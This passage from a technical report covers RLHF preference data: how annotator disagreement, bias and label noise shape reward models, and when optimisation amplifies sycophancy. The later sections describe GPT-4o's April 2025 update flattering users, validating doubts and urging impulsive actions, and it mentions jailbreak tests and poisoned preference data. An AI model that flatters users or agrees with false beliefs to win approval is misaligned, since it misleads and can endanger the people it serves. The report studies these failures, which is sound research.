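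$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. It is an answer's average win rate. Dividing by the number of answers doesn't change the order, so the sum of the win rates gives the same ranking.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developer compares only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If the developer also compares each with C, everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to C.

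| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A. If A–C and B–C pairs are each less than half as common as A–B pairs, A stays ahead; if they are more common than that, B overtakes it. The ranking therefore depends on how often the generative model happened to produce C while the developer was collecting data.

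B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But the developer didn't choose B for that reason and might not notice the switch.

A voting rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely rank B last, B's total falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how training works could steer a model this way.

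They also explain why random error is less of a problem than sincere disagreement. They show that training still ranks answers by their average value to people if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, provided the variation is not too unusual. Systematic disagreement breaks this condition because it raises the value of particular answers for some people and lowers it for others. Researchers have developed separate corrections for random label errors.

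### Losing the strength of a preference

Pairwise choices don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 point of value when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 50 points because the grant makes college affordable. Mentioning it raises the average value by 9.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons.

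The same thing can happen with medical advice. Most readers may prefer a short answer about a painkiller to one with a warning for people with kidney disease, even if some of those patients would suffer kidney failure without the warning. The patients at risk know what they need, but the majority outvotes them, whereas in the earlier example of a style of answer that is disastrous only in rare cases, annotators couldn't foresee the harm from the prompt.

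Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of outputs by their average value across annotators from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving extra weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

### Two remedies and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the simpler version, the network outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. If annotators preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$, the training loss is

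$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a score for $a$ exceeds one for $b$. A developer can then select answers by the low end of their range. Suppose one answer has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has 1.0 and 0.2. The first is better on average. But the score that each exceeds 99% of the time is −0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so a cautious system would choose the second.

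The team tested this on a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic, in which annotators had judged one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They did not give the reward model the criterion used for each pair. They then took jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The cautious versions used the low end of the range.

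| Training pairs and type of score | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, probabilities over fixed score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
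| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the estimated range cautiously roughly halved the rate compared with a single score, but reduced agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. Estimating the range without using it cautiously raised the rate. Even the best version did much worse than a reward model trained on harmlessness alone, which suggests that developers who know which pairs concern safety should keep them separate. The test measured scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

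The method also measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. In the simpler version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness pairs and 77% on the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that annotators were following different standards.

Cautious scoring penalises any disputed answer, whatever the reason. If a fifth of annotators reject accurate advice about vaccines, the accurate answer has a wide range of scores and may rank below a vague one. The estimated range also comes from the same pairwise choices, so it can't show whether the minority faces an inconvenience or a serious injury.

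Developers could instead estimate a separate score for each group and train the model to help whichever group fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r_g$ is the score for group $g$, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the RLHF objective. Maximizing the lowest group score keeps a majority from outvoting a minority, but it requires comparing scores between groups, which pairwise choices don't support. In the grant example, if both groups score 0 when the assistant leaves out the information, including it gives well-off students −1 and low-income students 50. The lowest score falls from 0 to −1, so the rule leaves the information out. If low-income students instead start at 20 and well-off students at 90, including it raises the lowest score from 20 to 70, so the rule includes it. The pairwise choices are the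 same in both cases because they depend only on score differences within each group, so someone has to set the starting points using other evidence.

Protecting groups also requires recording who belongs to them and having enough annotators in each. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the lynching conversation unsafe, but with so few raters the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. A harmed minority, such as patients with kidney disease, may not match any recorded category. A group with extreme demands can also block every answer that others need.

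### Where a reward model's bias comes from

Several teams have looked for bias in finished reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public models with the opinions of different groups of people, using PRISM and 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. For each question, she converted the model's scores for each possible answer into percentages and measured how closely these matched a group's actual answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

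The seven models varied widely in how well they matched people overall, with scores from 0.732 to 0.930 for all PRISM respondents together. But they largely matched the same groups best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups in the US surveys, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also found that the models sometimes gave the highest score to a stereotyped answer, though how they did so varied by model, and found no evidence that prompting could correct the biases.

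A high overall match with the public's answers might mean only that a reward model scores every option about equally, because this produces nearly equal percentages, which are fairly close to the answers of a divided public. The shared ranking of groups is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from the annotators or from the language models that the developers started with.

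Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced part of the bias to the starting model. They studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

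To check that this was more than an anecdote, the team used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and skill, and with "communion", such as friends and relationships. Across 27 positive questions, the Llama group consistently ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed, as expected, across 27 negative questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized.

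The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training. Christian and colleagues treated the difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models' log probabilities as a score, much as DPO does. In all 21 pairings, that score was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in the Llama model, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. When the team trained its own reward models under identical conditions, the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". The test used one-word answers, which are very different from a discharge summary, and neither word is unsafe. The result still matters to a hospital or carmaker because recruiting a balanced panel of annotators won't by itself remove the underlying model's leanings.

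Preference data can also add bias. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tracked gender and ethnicity through each stage of training a video generator. They examined two datasets of human choices between images, three reward models trained on them, and a video generator before and after training on those reward models. They tested the generator with prompts for 42 everyday activities, such as "A person is baking cookies", that gave no gender or ethnicity, and with another 294 prompts that each named one of seven ethnic groups. Three vision–language models classified the person in 16 frames of each video, and the team combined their classifications.

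Both preference datasets favoured one gender over the other in many activities and strongly favoured images of White people. The reward models amplified these preferences. Training the video generator on a reward model that favoured men or women shifted the people it depicted in the same direction. Training also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, so the videos looked better while the bias became more stable. Cai and colleagues then changed the mix of people in the preference data and used the new reward models to steer the generator, which suggests that the data caused at least part of the shift. Their measurements depend on automatic classifiers that recognise only men and women. The team combined three classifiers because single ones often gave unstable results.

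Working conditions may also bias preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or distress during annotation may shift what people reward. Suppose rested annotators choose a measured reply over a soothing one 60% of the time, and exhausted annotators only 30% of the time. If half the choices come from each condition, the measured reply wins 45% overall. Collecting more choices under the same conditions wouldn't correct the bias, and checks on agreement could miss it because annotators who share an exhausting schedule might agree with one another.

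Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their paper as a hypothesis and an audit framework. It includes five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from annotators. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers. Developers could start to test the idea by asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs early and late in a shift. However, public datasets usually lack the records of workload and breaks that would help explain any change.

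## Wrong labels in public health and the training methods that tolerate them

Some recorded preferences conflict because people hold different values, but others are mistakes, which researchers call label noise. Several teams have designed training methods that tolerate label noise. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested one on a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends mothers automated voice calls with health information. Health workers also phone some mothers themselves to keep them engaged, but they can't phone everyone. In the study's simulation, they could make 210 calls a week to a group of 2,100 mothers.

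### Deciding whom to call

The language model in this study writes a reward function and doesn't talk to the mothers. Someone types in a priority, such as a focus on young mothers with low incomes, and the model turns it into a short formula that awards points for keeping particular mothers engaged. A planning program then works out which calls would earn the most points over time. A badly written formula directs calls to the wrong women, and it is hard to tell from the formula alone who would be called.

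Kim and colleagues got the preferences from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than from health workers, because human annotation would have been expensive. For each of 190 priorities, they collected 20 candidate formulas, simulated the calls that each would produce, and had GPT-4o-mini compare 50 pairs, for a total of 9,500 pairs. It judged every pair 10 times, so the record for a pair might show a 7–3 split.

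Preferences in training can differ from those that matter in use. To simulate this, the team reversed a share $\alpha$ of them. If a share $q^*$ of judgements truly favours the first output, training sees

$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*)$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a 90% preference looks like a 66% preference. The team trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, with ordinary DPO, with DPO-PRO (its own robust version), and with Dr.DPO, an earlier robust version from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). In the table below, a larger $\rho$ means a stronger correction. "Points" are what the resulting calls scored under formulas people had written for the same priorities. "Wins" are the cases where GPT-4o-mini preferred these calls to those from a reference formula.

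| Training | Points, original labels | Points, 30% reversed | Wins, original labels | Wins, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.3$ | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

With $\rho=0.3$, DPO-PRO scored 6.1% more points than DPO on the original labels and 3.5% more on the altered ones, but its win rate did not improve consistently. Gemini 2.0, a larger commercial model, did better on both measures, with 6,073 points and a 24.8% win rate. It had no preference training but used simulated results to revise its formulas. However, it needs far more computation per request, and a charity with sensitive records may not want to depend on an outside service.

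Oddly, every training method scored higher after the team reversed 30% of the labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already very noisy and that the extra noise kept the model from fitting accidental patterns. If so, GPT-4o-mini's choices were unreliable to begin with, and the experiment is weak evidence of how the methods would handle occasional mistakes in good data.

When the request was to prioritize young and elderly mothers, the DPO model's formula also gave points for low education and low income, which the request hadn't mentioned. The DPO-PRO model's formula gave no points for income but still gave some for education. The study simulated the calls from real listening records and didn't measure anyone's health.

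On UltraFeedback, a general set of chatbot preferences, DPO-PRO did worse than DPO with 30% of labels reversed. It won 33% to 35% of comparisons, while DPO won 36% and Dr.DPO won 39%. With 60% reversed, DPO-PRO came out ahead by one to three points. But reversing 60% of labels turns a 90% preference for the better answer into 42%, so the labels favour the worse answer, and a method will look more robust just by learning less from them.

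### Undoing random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a correction for labels that are reversed at random. Suppose that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, whatever the pair. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{as labelled}}-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell_{\text{as labelled}}$ is the DPO loss for the recorded pair and $\ell_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss with winner and loser swapped.

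To see why this works, write $\ell_{\text{right}}$ for the loss with the truly better output as the winner and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ for the loss with the worse one as the winner. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell]=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{right}}-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{1-2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{right}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

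The two terms in $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ cancel. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell]=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell_{\text{right}}=\ell_{\text{right}}$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. With enough data, training on the faulty labels therefore has the same target as training on clean ones.

If $\varepsilon=0.2$, the recorded order gets a weight of $0.8/0.6=1.33$ and the reversed order gets $-0.2/0.6=-0.33$. Among 100 similar pairs, 80 have correct labels and 20 have wrong ones. The correct order receives a total weight of $80\times1.33-20\times0.33=100$, and the wrong order receives $20\times1.33-80\times0.33=0$.

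The weights grow quickly as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. They are 3 and −2 at 40%, 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%, and undefined at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Large weights of opposite sign amplify random variation in the dataset, and a small error in the estimate of $\varepsilon$ changes the weights a lot. Even at moderate error rates, the negative term lets the loss on a single pair fall without limit as the model grows more certain of the recorded order, so training keeps increasing that certainty after the model has learned the pair. The errors cancel only on average, but most datasets have one label per pair.

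### Label smoothing and worst-case training

Label smoothing is a milder approach. It keeps both weights positive:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{as labelled}}+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}$$

Label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.2$ trains the model toward 80% confidence in each recorded choice instead of certainty, which limits how far any single label can push it. But smoothing doesn't recover the loss that correct labels would give. If everyone would choose the same output on reflection and 20% of labels are wrong, ordinary DPO trains the model toward an 80% preference for that output. Smoothing lowers this to $0.8^2+0.2^2$, or 68%, so the better output still ranks first but by a smaller margin.

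Distributionally robust training doesn't assume that labels flip at a particular rate. It minimises the worst loss over all datasets close to the observed one:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\,:\,d(P,\,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_P(\pi)$$

Here $P_0$ is the observed data, $d$ measures how much another dataset $P$ differs from it, and $\rho$ is the largest difference allowed. Dr.DPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $d$. Kim and colleagues object that the worst-case dataset can then give heavy weight to prompts and answers that hardly ever occur, which makes training too cautious. They add that earlier methods could solve only an approximation of the problem. As written, the formula also emphasises pairs with a high loss, which often include wrongly labelled pairs.

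Training data can have flaws other than wrong labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* tests one such flaw by adding poor film reviews to the examples that a model imitated before preference training, without changing the preference pairs. DPO then earned less reward, but the gap closed once training had moved the model far from its starting point.

DPO-PRO treats the prompts and outputs as reliable and varies only the preferences. If $q$ is the recorded share of judgements for the first output, training replaces it with

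$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}&\text{if the model favours the first output}\\[4pt]\min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}&\text{if it favours the second}\end{cases}$$

The adjustment always goes against the model's current preference. Suppose GPT-4o-mini chose one formula over another in 7 of 10 judgements. With $\rho=0.1$, a model that already favours that formula is trained towards 55.5% instead of 70%. With $\rho=0.3$, the target drops to 45%, so training pushes the model back whenever it starts to favour the formula, and it ends up with no preference. At the same $\rho$, an 8–2 split still produces a weak preference of 58%.

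When all 10 judgements agree, the square root is zero and the method is identical to ordinary DPO. In a companion paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Kim and colleagues explain that the same is true when a pair has only one label, as in most human preference data, unless the developer first smooths the labels.

### Building errors into the prediction

Another approach leaves the model's preference alone and changes what it predicts about the label. If $p$ is the model's probability for the correct choice, it should expect to see that choice recorded with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, and the loss is

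$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which gives this formula with $\varepsilon=0.05$ because half of all random answers are right. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a loss for both reward models and DPO that differs from this formula only by a constant. They call the DPO version UDPO.

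Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss gives little weight to labels that are very unlikely under the model. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 1% and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the pair's gradient is about a fiftieth as large as it would be in DPO. This helps if the label is a mistake. But if the model is confidently wrong about a rare danger and the annotator has labeled it correctly, the correction has little effect on the model.

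Wang and colleagues tested the methods on HH, a set of conversations, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. They randomly reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already in the data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred each trained Llama-3.2-3B model to its version before preference training. IPO is a DPO variant designed to prevent overconfidence rather than correct labels.

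| Training | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Flip-corrected loss | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

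Label smoothing hardly helped. The flip-corrected loss kept most of its performance with 40% of labels reversed, despite its large weights, and UDPO did slightly better in most columns. The 0% columns are the most relevant to real use because they contain only natural errors. In those columns, UDPO beat DPO by 5 points on HH and 14 on TL;DR. But IPO did as well as UDPO on unaltered TL;DR without correcting any labels, so much of the TL;DR gain may come from restraining an overconfident model.

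Developers rarely know the true error rate. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm to their method, but the proof assumes that everyone would choose the same output if nobody made mistakes. Suppose instead that 70% of people sincerely prefer one answer, 30% prefer the other, and every label is correct. If the developer assumes an error rate of 20%, the model predicts that 83% of people prefer the first answer. If the developer assumes 40%, it predicts that everyone does. Overestimating the error rate can therefore erase real minority views, such as those of groups that judge harm differently.

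### Errors that depend on the pair

Annotators are more likely to make mistakes on long or difficult answers. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a separate error rate for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is, and the gap between the model's scores for them. They use this rate in the same loss as above. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training can reverse the label and favour the rejected answer.

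To test the method, they removed pairs with nearly equal scores from UltraFeedback and reversed 10% to 40% of the rest, chosen by a formula based on features of the text. At 40%, a small model trained with DPO picked the better of two test answers 51.9% of the time, little better than chance. The flip-corrected loss did worse, at 47.7%. It corrects uniformly for 40% errors, so it still treats the recorded winner as probably better, even among pairs whose labels are nearly all reversed. The new method reached 70.8%. Its lead over DPO was smaller when DeepSeek-V3 compared answers the models wrote. Against the model before preference training, DPO won 64.4% of comparisons and the new method 69.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, judged by GPT-4o, the figures were 56.1% and 68.5%.

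This test favours the method because the artificial errors came from the same type of formula that the method fits to find them, and real errors may not follow such a formula. The estimator used only the lengths of the answers, which made its task somewhat harder. Reversing human labels because of how a text looks is also dangerous. If annotators rightly reject long answers that contain an easily missed wrong dose, a method that has learned to treat labels on long answers as unreliable could turn some of those rejections into endorsements. People can also use features such as length to find suspect labels and check them, which is safer than reversing them automatically.

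Some labels are uninformative rather than wrong, because the two outputs are equally good or equally bad. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's influence among the possibilities that the label is correct, that it is reversed, and that the pair is effectively a tie. The division depends on the model's own preference, compared with its average over recent training. Strong agreement with the label counts as evidence that it is correct, strong disagreement as evidence that it is reversed, and a weak preference either way as evidence of a tie. The loss for a tie discourages the model from favouring either output.

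When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, the model trained with their method won 68.5% of comparisons against one trained with DPO on the same data. They also reversed 5% to 30% of the labels. With 30% reversed, their model beat a DPO model trained on the unaltered data in 61.9% of comparisons on the Vicuna test, while a model trained with Dr.DPO beat it in 33.8%. But the test has only 80 questions, and a reward model was the judge.

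Cho and colleagues also checked the tie weight on MultiPref, a set of preferences with several human judgements per pair. The average weight was 0.081 for pairs on which the annotators agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed, and 0.100 where most had called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but the differences are tiny. The reversal weight seems far too high. With 5% of labels artificially reversed, the method assigned about 27% of its total weight to reversals. Some of this may reflect natural errors, and a separate control reduces the influence of uncertain cases. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights only direct training and don't show which labels are wrong.

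### Flipped comparisons between images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on pairwise comparisons made by a vision–language model. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, and each image's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. To test robustness, the team reversed each comparison with 10% probability.

On a benchmark of how faithfully images follow their prompts, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 69.5 after training on the original comparisons and 67.9 after training on the altered ones. The errors removed about a fifth of the gain. Two measures of image quality also fell slightly.

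The small loss makes sense because the errors are random. An image that should beat all seven others now wins 90% of its comparisons on average, and one that should lose them all wins 10%. The rewards move closer together but keep their order, and the training method restores their spread by rescaling them within each group of eight. Consistent errors don't average out. In the same study, training on HPSv2, an image-scoring model biased towards strong colours, oversaturated the images and lowered the benchmark score to 58.8, below its starting value.

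### What the guarantees assume

| Study | Source of the preferences | Artificial errors | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30% reversed | Human-written formulas, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wang and colleagues (text) | Public preference datasets | 20% or 40% reversed | GPT-5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Public preference datasets | 10–40% reversed, depending on the text | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, altered-label-free test pairs |
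| Cho and colleagues | Public preference datasets | 5–30% reversed, up to 30% ties | A reward model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues (images) | A vision–language model | 10% reversed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image-quality models |

Each of these studies tested robustness mainly by adding artificial errors to the labels. Some also trained on unaltered data with natural errors, but nobody had established which of those labels were wrong. The results show that a model trained on many reversed labels can still produce text or images that an automatic judge prefers. None of the studies measured safety, so they don't show that the model produces fewer dangerous outputs.

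The mathematical guarantees also require an error rate that is known or can be estimated. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another 27% of the time, so an estimate of that size may well count sincere disagreement as error.

The most important assumption for safety is that errors are not systematic. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of all pairs, but 5% of the pairs involve a dangerous drug interaction that they overlook 80% of the time. They mislabel about 17% of the other pairs. On the drug pairs, ordinary DPO learns to favour the dangerous answer with 80% confidence. The flip-corrected loss with $\varepsilon=0.2$ improves the average pair, but on the drug pairs it treats the labels of the 20% of annotators who noticed the interaction as errors and trains the model towards complete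 confidence in the dangerous answer.

If every annotator overlooks the interaction, the error can't be detected from the labels alone. DPO-PRO makes no adjustment when annotators are unanimous. Methods that rely on the model's own predictions can't help if the model makes the same mistake, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the model and its reference model share systematic errors. An attacker who corrupts preference data can also create systematic errors, because they have no reason to choose which labels to corrupt at random.

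Finding such errors takes information from outside the dataset. A hospital could have specialists carefully relabel a random sample of pairs. With 400 pairs and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to set $\varepsilon$. But only about 20 of those pairs would involve the drug interaction, and the margin of error for those 20 would be about 18 points. The hospital would have to sample each known hazard separately, and it would still miss the hazards that its specialists overlook.

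## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and optimisation for approval

Labelling errors that most annotators share are the hardest to correct, and approval of flattery may be one of them. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

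### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The developers decide how much weight each signal gets. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

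A user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas a pairwise preference requires comparing two. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer therefore doesn't show that the user would have chosen it over an honest one. The user also wrote the prompt and may hold the belief that the answer ought to correct.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this explanation an early assessment and did not say what the signal measured. Neither post reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs data.

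The explanation is plausible, because changing the signals' weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 80% for the primary signal and 20% for the thumbs signal, the correction leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

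The update did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI therefore judged the update partly by pairwise choices, even though the reward it describes adding came from ratings of single answers. The test was also partly circular, because training on thumbs ratings should raise the number of thumbs-up whether or not the answers improve.

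Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By 27 April the company could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on 28 April began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither post gives the number of harmful answers, so the case doesn't provide a failure rate.

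OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B test results look good, and to test for sycophancy before release.

### When optimisation increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with a false belief. Take a prompt that expresses such a belief, and let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average over agreeing answers of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the multiplier from the RLHF solution, and $m_0$ its average over correcting ones. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

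$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 above every correction, the share rises to 29% with $\beta=1$ and to 65% with $\beta=0.25$. If the reference model almost never agrees, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so the share changes little unless the gap between the multipliers is very large.

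When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers. Strong optimisation gives the highest-scoring answers much larger multipliers than the rest, so comparing average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will increase.

Best-of-N selection shows this. The system generates $N$ answers and gives the user the one with the highest score. Consider two prompts on which 20% of the model's answers agree with a false belief. On prompt A, every agreeing answer outscores every correction. On prompt B, corrections score 1, most agreeing answers (15% of all answers) score 0, and a few persuasive ones (5%) score 2. Agreeing answers on prompt B average 0.5, less than corrections, so the reward model appears to discourage them.

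On prompt A, the selected answer agrees unless all $N$ answers are corrections, so the probability that it agrees is $1-0.8^N$. On prompt B, it agrees if at least one answer scores 2 or if all score 0, so the probability is $1-0.95^N+0.15^N$.

| Answers generated | Prompt A: selected answer agrees | Prompt B: selected answer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 12% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
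| 8 | 83% | 34% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 96% |

A developer who tested prompt B with two answers would conclude that selection reduces sycophancy. With 16 answers, it nearly triples it.

The gap in scores comes only from annotators' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward favours agreement on average when their average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. Near-unanimous choices have a large effect on this average. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine such pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be plainly dangerous. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction, but only because the annotators recognise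 the danger in the tenth pair.

The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example with "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the team applied best-of-$N$ selection to a chatbot's own answers, sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

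The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

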